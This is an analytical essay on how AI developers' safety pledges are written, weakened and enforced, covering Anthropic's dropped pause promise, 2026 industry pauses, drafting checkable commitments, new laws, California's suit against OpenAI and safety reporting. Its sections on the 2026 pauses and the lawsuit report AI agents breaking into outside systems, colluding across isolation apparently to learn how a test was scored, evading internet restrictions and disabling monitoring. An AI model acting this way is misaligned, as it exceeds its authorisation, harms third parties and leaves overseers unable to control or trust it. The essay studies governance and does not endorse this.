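Anthropic gives the collective action problem as its main reason for withdrawing the promise. It argues that a careful company that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore withdrew the promise because of competition it expected, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

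Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in more detail and takes much of the responsibility for it. He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were difficult but achievable. For example, it got many departments to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons. But the next targets included protecting models from the best-resourced states, and Karnofsky saw no way for Anthropic to do that within about two years unless it stopped developing AI, possibly for years. Staff could not plan sensibly for a target they didn't expect to reach.

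Karnofsky also argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop work, so there was enormous pressure to find that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he says he felt the pressure. NASA's managers had a similar incentive when they classified how serious the loss of foam was.

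Finally, Karnofsky doubts that a pause by one company would alarm others. For a long time, a developer may be unable to show that its model is safe or to convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its models would help people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large experiment, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in that situation might only seem alarmist and lose staff and investors to its rivals.

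The argument about distorted judgment is the most persuasive of these, because it applies to any promise under which bad news has serious consequences for the company and the company decides whether the news is bad. But instead of removing the consequences, the company could let somebody else decide, as the US Navy does with its submarines. Karnofsky would probably answer that few outside organisations are ready to do this for AI. Anthropic promises outside reviews of its risk reports, but it has to obtain one only for extremely capable models and heavily redacted reports, or when a trust that helps oversee the company asks for it.

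### What critics and later versions added

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would probably have broken. They also value the new reports, which cover some models used only internally. But they still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Such a release would have broken the old promise and caused a public scandal, whereas a report that admits a high risk and explains why the company is going ahead will attract less attention.

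They also think Anthropic could have promised more without depending on its rivals. For example, it could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. The collective action problem is a good reason not to promise to stop alone, but it doesn't explain why the company left out promises like these.

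Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since February, with some changes strengthening the policy and others weakening it. In April it added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The July version says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. This creates no obligation, because any company is free to consider pausing.

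Another change in April did strengthen oversight. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors, can now demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. In July, however, the company clarified its threshold for AI that automates AI research, making it harder to cross. The threshold would not apply if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. This threshold also helps determine when Anthropic must obtain an outside review.

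Anthropic has met some of its new goals. One was to build a method that finds weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company achieved this on 6 October, almost three months early. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results. However, Anthropic itself chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. It had also said at the outset that it was moderately confident of success, so meeting the goal does not show what the company would do if safety work required giving up a product.

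### Four companies and their pledges

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. One of the institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

For its index, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

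| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

These grades are less precise than they look. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and readers can't see how far the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

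The institute also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2025 it organised a statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models and add their own safety controls.

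None of this weakens the finding about pauses much, because anyone can compare the old and new policies without relying on the grades. The case against Anthropic is well documented, and the company itself describes what it changed. The institute gives less detail about the others. Its reviewers observed that OpenAI could now adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backslid. The four companies changed their promises before they had to keep them, and nobody has shown that any of them continued with a model that its original promise would have required it to stop.

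### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the index, OpenAI and Anthropic began to pause some of their work. The events that led to the pauses began between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

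On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and it stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

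In another incident, on 20 September, an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use in which its most capable models had access to tools. The Associated Press linked this larger pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

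On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses delayed the companies in a very competitive market, which contradicts the simplest sceptical view, that companies never slow down voluntarily. But a pause shows that a promise worked only if the company paused because it had promised to, rather than because something had just gone wrong.

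OpenAI's decision about Astra on 7 August is the strongest candidate for a kept commitment. Its framework already required safeguards during development for any model at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule that level out. But it acted less than three weeks after discovering its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the framework may not have been enough by itself. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules because of the breach, which suggests the company did not think the existing rules were adequate.

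The other pauses have a weaker connection to earlier promises. OpenAI's suspension of tool use in September covered much more than one model at a particular danger level, and it followed an incident. Anthropic's pause in August also came after its models had attacked real targets, and by then its policy had no general requirement to pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. It followed a test result, as decisions under a safety framework are supposed to, but the press reports do not connect it to any particular rule, and it came after two months of bad publicity.

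Organisations often become careful after an accident, as NASA did after Challenger. NASA's commitment weakened only later, when the budget was tight. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks when the companies gave a length, and the companies themselves decided when it was safe to continue. The pauses also overlapped, so neither company was tested by a long pause while its closest rival carried on.

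Anthropic's decision, announced on 30 November, to pause the general release of new advanced models is a better test. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, moved technical staff to safety and security work, and began building computer systems to better protect its model weights. It promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. He described the delays in launching models as costly.

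Nothing in the published policy appears to have required this either. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing it, that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic was willing to hold back in November, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without binding itself in advance. But Karnofsky also said he did not expect any leading company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one, and six weeks is probably too short to prove him wrong.

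Anthropic also had political reasons to set an example. Amodei used the essay to call for compulsory testing by government agencies or other outsiders and for stronger risk assessments of models that companies use internally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing proposals on how fast AI development should go. This advocacy partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. It also means the pause helped Amodei make his case to lawmakers.

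Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when this requires near-term sacrifices and sometimes doesn't. Such sacrifices may now be harder to make. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the pause. Investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. As a listed company, it will have to answer to shareholders for future delays, and its managers will have profit forecasts to meet.

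## Writing a commitment so that dropping it is visible and costly

OpenAI's promise of computing power was hard to check partly because it set no yearly amounts and required no published figures. Including both could have let outsiders see within a year whether the team was getting the computing power, though it would not have made OpenAI provide it. A company that wants people to rely on its promise can write it so that they would notice a breach, and the law can then make the breach expensive.

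### The seven elements

A checkable commitment specifies a trigger, an action, a person responsible, a deadline, the evidence that will show compliance, the permitted exceptions and a procedure for changing it. Nobody can show that a company has broken the pledge "We will not release unsafe models", because the company decides which models are unsafe. A developer could rewrite the pledge as follows, with numbers to suit its own products.

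| Element | Rewritten pledge | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | If a new model scores above 60% on our published biology test, or our testers cannot rule out that it would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, | Deciding after the results are in that the rule does not apply |
| Action | we will not release it until outside specialists have attacked its safeguards for 500 hours without obtaining usable instructions. | A token response, such as another meeting |
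| Person responsible | Our chief safety officer will sign the decision to release. | Managers each assuming that somebody else has checked |
| Deadline | All tests will end at least 21 days before release. | Squeezing the tests into the last week |
| Evidence | On the day of release we will publish the scores, the test dates, the hours of attack and the signed decision. | Claims of compliance that nobody can check |
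| Exceptions | We may first give the model to up to 50 outside researchers to study its safeguards, and will publish each exception within 14 days. | Waivers that pile up in internal files |
| Change | We will publish any weaker wording 90 days before it takes effect. It will not apply to models already in training. | Rewriting the rule to fit a model that has failed |

The new pledge covers only biological weapons, which is much less than the old one covered, so the developer would need a separate pledge for each serious danger. The developer could keep the general sentence as a statement of purpose, but outsiders could hold it only to the specific pledges.

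Drafting is easiest when it starts with the action, because that is the part that requires the company to give something up. The drafter should work out what the company would do anyway for business reasons, and promise more than that. The drafter can also apply the draft to the company's last few releases. If it would not have delayed or changed any of them, it may only describe existing practice. Then someone outside the company should try to describe a breach and name the document that would reveal it. If they can't, the draft is still too vague.

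A good pledge names both the person responsible for it and whoever can overrule that person, and requires anyone who does so to give their reasons in writing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, oversees resources for the policy and receives reports of breaches. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it, which the board must approve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject its safety group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

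Anthropic's new 14-day wait is a real promise with only some of the elements. The rule is experimental and covers any model that "advances the AI frontier", according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The action and the deadline are clear, but an outsider could check the promise only by knowing when training ended and when the research began. Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier.

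### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold is useful under pressure because it is hard to dispute, but it can be wrong. AI tests change so quickly that a number may mean little a year later. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold safety buffer between its current models and the danger level, and set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. The company dropped both figures in 2024, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not yet support a precise buffer.

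Some thresholds contain numbers but still depend on judgement. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling the speed would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. But Anthropic must also estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and decide whether AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase, and honest experts could disagree about both.

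Commitments that rely on judgement are vulnerable to pressure, because the people who decide whether a model is dangerous know how their answer will affect the company. Karnofsky described feeling that pressure at Anthropic. A drafter can reduce it by requiring a pause whenever the company cannot rule out a danger. If the danger had to be proven first, the company could carry on while experts argued. OpenAI followed this approach in August when it paused Astra, which it had not yet classified as a critical cybersecurity risk, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

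If a company must act whenever it "cannot rule out" a danger, some of its precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. That is acceptable when the precaution is a few weeks of extra testing, but much harder to accept when it is an indefinite halt. This kind of trigger therefore works best with a modest first action, such as restricting access, and a deadline for finishing the investigation.

The rewritten pledge uses both methods. A high score triggers the action automatically, and testers can also trigger it after a low score, but they cannot cancel it after a high one. However, a test becomes useless once every new model exceeds the threshold or developers learn to train for it. The company could promise that when this happens, it will treat every new model as dangerous until it has replaced the test.

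### Promises that depend on competitors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have competitor clauses, but they work in opposite directions. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may relax them. It wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

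Anthropic starts with what it plans to do alone and may add to it. Appendix A of its current policy covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
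- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture" of those competitors, and delay its own work until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will "not necessarily delay" for it.

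Such clauses are meant to address a collective action problem. OpenAI has said that its pause in September hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard, and it wants common standards so that careful companies are not at a disadvantage. A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to adopt strong safeguards, because a rival that can prove it has them gets a more careful competitor in return.

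This depends on companies knowing what their rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. Its second scenario is especially demanding. It requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to keep the commitment from taking effect. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, all five would provide it only about a third of the time.

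Mistakes pose a different problem for OpenAI's clause. If a company reviews ten rival releases a year and has a 5% chance each time of wrongly judging the rival's safeguards inadequate, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one such mistake that year. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts should reduce that risk, but it does the confirming itself. None of the four conditions requires it to restore a safeguard when the rival improves. If every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful company would effectively set the industry's standards, and each of the others would stay a little above it.

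OpenAI's most useful condition is public acknowledgement, because it lets critics examine an exception that might otherwise go unnoticed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the clause appeared soon after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Anthropic has a similar protection. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish the comparison and explain what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

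Most promises do not need a competitor clause. Finishing tests three weeks before release, or publishing the results, is too small a burden to make a company lose to its rivals, so it can promise these things unconditionally. For a long pause, a competitor clause may be the only way to get a promise that the company will keep. The clause should name an outsider to confirm the facts about the rival, relax only the safeguard in question, and expire after perhaps 90 days unless the company shows that the reason still holds.

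### Budgets, notice periods and redlines

A company can ring-fence a safety budget so that managers cannot spend it on anything else when money is short. The promise should give the budget as a share of current spending, so that it grows with the company, and should list what counts as safety work. Without that list, a company could meet most of the promise by monitoring its own products, with little left for research on future dangers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. If that applied to all of its work, monitoring would take up a sixth of its computing power, which would be most of the budget for a company that had promised 20% for "safety".

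The finance director should certify the figure every quarter, and any unspent amount should carry over to the next quarter. A ring-fence guarantees only that the company spends the money, not that the work is good.

A notice period requires a company to announce a weaker rule some time before it takes effect. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before its effective date, which allows it to give no notice. A 90-day notice period would have stopped it from relaxing its security standard just before a release in May 2025. It would have had to meet the old standard or delay the model, and outsiders would have had time to question the reason for the change. Stricter rules need no notice, because nobody relies on the weaker rules they replace.

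The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI had good reasons to revise it, since much of the text dated from 2023 and the company said it was strengthening its safeguards. But a company should finish judging a model under the rules that applied when its training began, unless the new rules are stricter.

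A redline, which is a copy of a document that marks every deletion and addition, is better than a summary because the company does not choose which changes to mention or how to describe them. Anthropic keeps a changelog, which is often frank. In the July entry, for example, the company discloses that it now has to share its fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of with all regular-clearance staff. The February rewrite was the most important so far, but its entry is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate summary. A complete redline of such a large rewrite would have been hard to read. In such cases, the company should list each old promise and say whether it has kept, changed or dropped it.

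### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives a company's promises legal force. The text quoted by METR requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and clearly publish a framework. The developer must review the framework every year and justify material changes within 30 days, though the justification can come after the change. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million.

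New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union can impose a stronger penalty. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it is meeting its duties under the EU's AI Act. One of the Code's measures, which METR reproduces, requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, so that the next trigger is set before a model reaches it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding information, ordering changes and imposing fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million,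 whichever is higher.

The size of the fine makes a large difference. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a launch and cost a company €100 million. A fine of about €1 million would not change the company's decision, even if it were certain to pay. If the company had a turnover of €40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, and a one-in-twelve chance of paying it would cancel out the gain from breaking the promise. The comparison is not exact, because the Commission enforces only the Act, which does not cover every promise a company makes, and it may never impose the maximum.

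Companies have responded to these laws partly by writing separate documents for them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI adds that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles its SB 53 duties in separate compliance documents. This separation could be practical, since legal definitions don't always suit engineers. But a company might break its better-known voluntary policy without breaking the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, so anyone relying on a promise needs to check which document contains it.

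### California's case against OpenAI

Older laws can also apply to a company's safety promises. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

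The first claim is that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The state alleges that the company promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, but broke its internal policies and continued its experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is that this conduct created a public nuisance, which legally means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

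According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control more than 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalty would be only $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every person who had relied on a misleading statement. An order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the penalty, since it might affect how the company trains and tests every future model.

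OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

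Vague promises make a case like this harder for both sides. The state has to show that general assurances about monitoring were misleading, and OpenAI has to show that its monitoring was as good as people would have expected from them. If the company had promised to check each test environment on a stated schedule and keep records, those records would settle much of the dispute.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

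Companies may respond to such cases by promising less. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a strict framework but can comply with a weak one without effort, so a cautious lawyer would replace "we will" with "we aim to". Anthropic's February policy, which turned several commitments into recommendations and goals, appeared less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law led Anthropic to promise less, because work on the policy had begun a year earlier and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. A fine of $1 million is also too small to explain much, since a fine that hardly deters a rich company from breaking a promise would hardly deter it from making one.

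Large lawsuits are a more plausible deterrent, but they could also discourage developers from making promises and from being open. Associated Press reports that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings.

Prosecutors and lawmakers can reduce this effect by treating an honest failure more leniently than a hidden one. A company that promptly reports and corrects its own breach could pay a small penalty, while one that conceals the breach or makes false statements pays a large one. SB 53 already does this in part, since its ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Losing some promises may even be useful if they were never going to affect a decision, because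 customers and regulators are better off knowing that a company has promised nothing than relying on a pledge it would not have kept.

But that is little comfort if the danger remains and nobody has promised to deal with it. The objection is strongest against laws that enforce only what a company chooses to write. It is much weaker when the law also sets a minimum, which a company cannot escape by promising less. The EU's Code partly does this by specifying what a framework must contain, and Newsom's recommendations would go further by letting California set the baseline standards itself. Companies could then compete by promising more than the minimum, but they would still need a reason to, such as a customer who asks for the promise in a contract.

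## What an annual safety report should contain, and whether such reports change conduct

A customer with a safety promise in its contract still has to find out whether the company is keeping it, and the company holds most of the evidence. An annual safety report publishes that evidence on a known date. The best evidence on whether publishing such information changes behaviour comes from American mines.

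### The ten items

The template below is for an AI developer, though most of it would also suit a refinery or an aircraft maker.

| Item | What the company publishes | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's promises | Each promise word for word, marked kept, partly kept or broken, with the evidence | Promises that have disappeared |
| Resources | Safety staff, money and computing power, planned and spent, as amounts and as shares of the total | Underfunding |
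| Tests | The tests on each release, the date they ended and the days left before release | Testing that loses time to the launch date |
| Exceptions | Each waiver, the person who granted it, the reason and the expiry date | Waivers that have become routine |
| Corrective actions | The number open, the number past their original deadline and the age of the oldest | Known faults that nobody is fixing |
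| Incidents and near misses | Each event above a fixed level of severity, with the dates it began and the company discovered it | Slow detection and repeated failures |
| Rule changes | Old and new wording, marked tighter or looser | Erosion by rewording |
| Dissent | The number of formal safety objections, the number that managers overruled, and the most serious one in the objector's words | Warnings that went nowhere |
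| Next year's targets | Figures and dates | Goals too vague to miss |
| Signature | The name of an officer who certifies the report | A report that nobody answers for |

Corrective actions are the repairs and changes a company decides to make after a test, audit or incident. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

The first item should quote the promise exactly because a paraphrase can weaken it, as happened with OpenAI's pledge of computing power. A reader who saw only the newer version would not have known what to look for.

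An annual safety report should give both the resources the company planned for safety work and the resources it actually used. If a team planned for 50 people and hired 30, the company may have struggled to recruit, or it may have frozen the posts when money was short. Readers can't tell which from the figures alone, but they can ask the company to explain the shortfall.

Companies would probably resist reporting dissent more than any other item. A count of zero is hard to interpret, since employees may have had no objections or may have been afraid to raise them. Letting objectors describe the most serious case themselves, anonymously, would make the report less dependent on managers' summaries of their own critics. Anthropic already collects some of what this item needs. Its staff can report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and its board receives an update on those reports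 every quarter. The policy allows the company to tell the public about a serious confirmed breach but does not require it to, and does not commit the company to publishing the number of reports. Publishing that number would take the company very little work.

### Two years at an invented company

A hypothetical AI developer has promised to spend 20% of its computing power on safety. It publishes these figures in its first two annual reports.

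| Indicator | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of computing power | 12% | 9% |
| Median days from final test to release | 21 | 9 |
| Exceptions granted | 2 | 7 |
| Corrective actions overdue | 5% | 18% |
| Releases | 5 | 6 |
| Serious accidents | 0 | 0 |

If the company published only the last two lines, it could claim a record of 11 releases without an accident, but that would be weak evidence of safety. If every release carries the same chance, p, of a serious accident, the chance of 11 safe releases in a row is (1 − p)¹¹. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a reader can rule out only values of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. At a risk of 24% per release, its chance is 0.76¹¹, or just under 5%, so the record is compatible with any risk up to about that level.

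The true risk may be far below 24%, but we can't tell from the accident count whether a company's risk is one in a thousand or one in five. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1% would take 299 releases without an accident, or more than 54 years at this company's pace.

The other four figures, which measure process, are the informative ones, and they all got worse together. The company broke its promise on computing power in the first year and broke it by more in the second. Its engineers lost more than half the time they had to act on their final results. It also granted more exceptions and fell further behind on known faults.

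Some of the change could be due to chance. If the company had granted exceptions at the same underlying rate per release in both years, there would still have been about a 14% chance of at least seven of the nine exceptions falling in the second year. The figure for computing power doesn't need to be adjusted for chance, because it measures what the company did, which can be compared with the 20% it had promised.

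The report should also list the gap between final test and release for each model, not only the median. In the second year, the six gaps might have been 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 and 30 days. The median is 9 days, but the company released one model only three days after its final test. Three days may have been enough for a minor update, but if that model was the company's most powerful, the median leaves out the most important fact in the report.

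Process indicators cannot measure the danger itself. Nobody knows how much risk the company added when it cut 21 days to 9, and a developer with excellent figures could be testing for the wrong things.

### Why definitions must stay fixed

The invented company could make its second year look much better without lying. Suppose it uses another 14% of its computing power to run the filters on its products, and in the second year it starts counting this as safety work. Its reported safety share would rise from 12% to 23%, past the promised 20%, even though the share for the original work fell to 9%.

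The company could also report amounts instead of shares. If its total computing power tripled between the two years, 9% of the new total would be more than twice 12% of the old one, and the company could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety computing. The template therefore includes both the amount and the share.

Other indicators have loopholes too. A manager can clear a list of overdue actions by extending the deadlines, so the report should measure delays from the original deadline. A company can report fewer exceptions by loosening its rules, and readers will notice this only if the same report lists the rule changes. Anthropic, for example, doubled the interval between its rounds of tests, so a delay like the one it had disclosed would no longer count as a lapse.

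When a company has to change a definition, it should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least two years, and recalculate earlier years where it can. Companies also need to use the same definition if their figures are to be compared. If one developer counts only researchers as safety staff and another includes its lawyers and content moderators, a table comparing their numbers would mislead readers.

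Test scores are the hardest measures to keep fixed, because models outgrow the tests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in one of its assessments than before. Its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what the models could do, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A table that kept using the old tests would show flat scores even as the models became more capable. The company should mark such a test as outgrown and name its replacement. Days before release and overdue repairs do not become outdated in this way, and they can stay in the table for decades.

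### When mine owners had to tell their investors

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a short section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section required companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their US mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual financial reports. They had to list serious violations, proposed fines, deaths and legal disputes, even if the mine was a small part of the business. If an inspector ordered miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the company also had to announce the order within four business days.

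The rule was unusual because the facts it covered were already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects mines, had published them on its website since 2000. Few people looked, and those who did had to work out which parent company owned each subsidiary and add up the figures for its mines. The rule put the same facts where investors and journalists would see them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, tested whether the rule made mines safer. They compared mines with SEC-registered owners to other mines, before and after the rule. Hausman used the same method for nuclear reactors. The published study reports fewer violations, fewer injuries and lower productivity. The percentages come from an earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial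 Information through Financial Reports* (2016).

In that version, the data ran from 2002 to 2013 and the rule covered 151 companies. Citations for safety violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the mines outside the rule, and injuries per hour worked fell by about 13%. The estimates ranged from 11% to 13% for citations and from 12% to 16% for injuries, depending on the statistical method.

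Leniency by inspectors seems unlikely to explain the fall in citations. Inspectors might have wanted to spare a company because a serious citation would now embarrass its owner. But they would then probably have downgraded serious violations to minor ones, which the company did not have to report, and minor citations fell as well. Leniency also does not easily explain the fall in injuries.

Christensen and colleagues tested whether listed companies had simply reacted more strongly to the public anger after the explosion. They looked at 2006, when another mining disaster led to a law that applied to every mine, and found that the two groups of mines responded alike. The groups' records had also followed similar paths before 2010, and listed companies did not start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. No single check is decisive, but together they make the disclosure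 rule the most likely cause.

### What the improvement cost

Work slowed as it became safer. In coal mines, where output is easy to measure, tons per hour worked fell by 7.1%. The researchers estimate that wages were about an eighth of a coal mine's revenue, so the loss was roughly 0.9% of revenue. Some accounts, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, give 0.9% as the fall in productivity, which makes the effect on the miners' output seem much smaller than it was.

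By a rough calculation, the lost output was worth about $1.8 million for each injury prevented. Injuries fell by about 0.2 a year for every 100 full-time miners, counting only those that killed someone, disabled them permanently or kept them off work for at least a week. Output fell by 7.1%, and at $25 an hour, 7.1% of those 100 miners' yearly wages is about $355,000. The $1.8 million is probably too high for coal, because the output figure comes from coal mines alone, and injuries there fell by more than in other mines.

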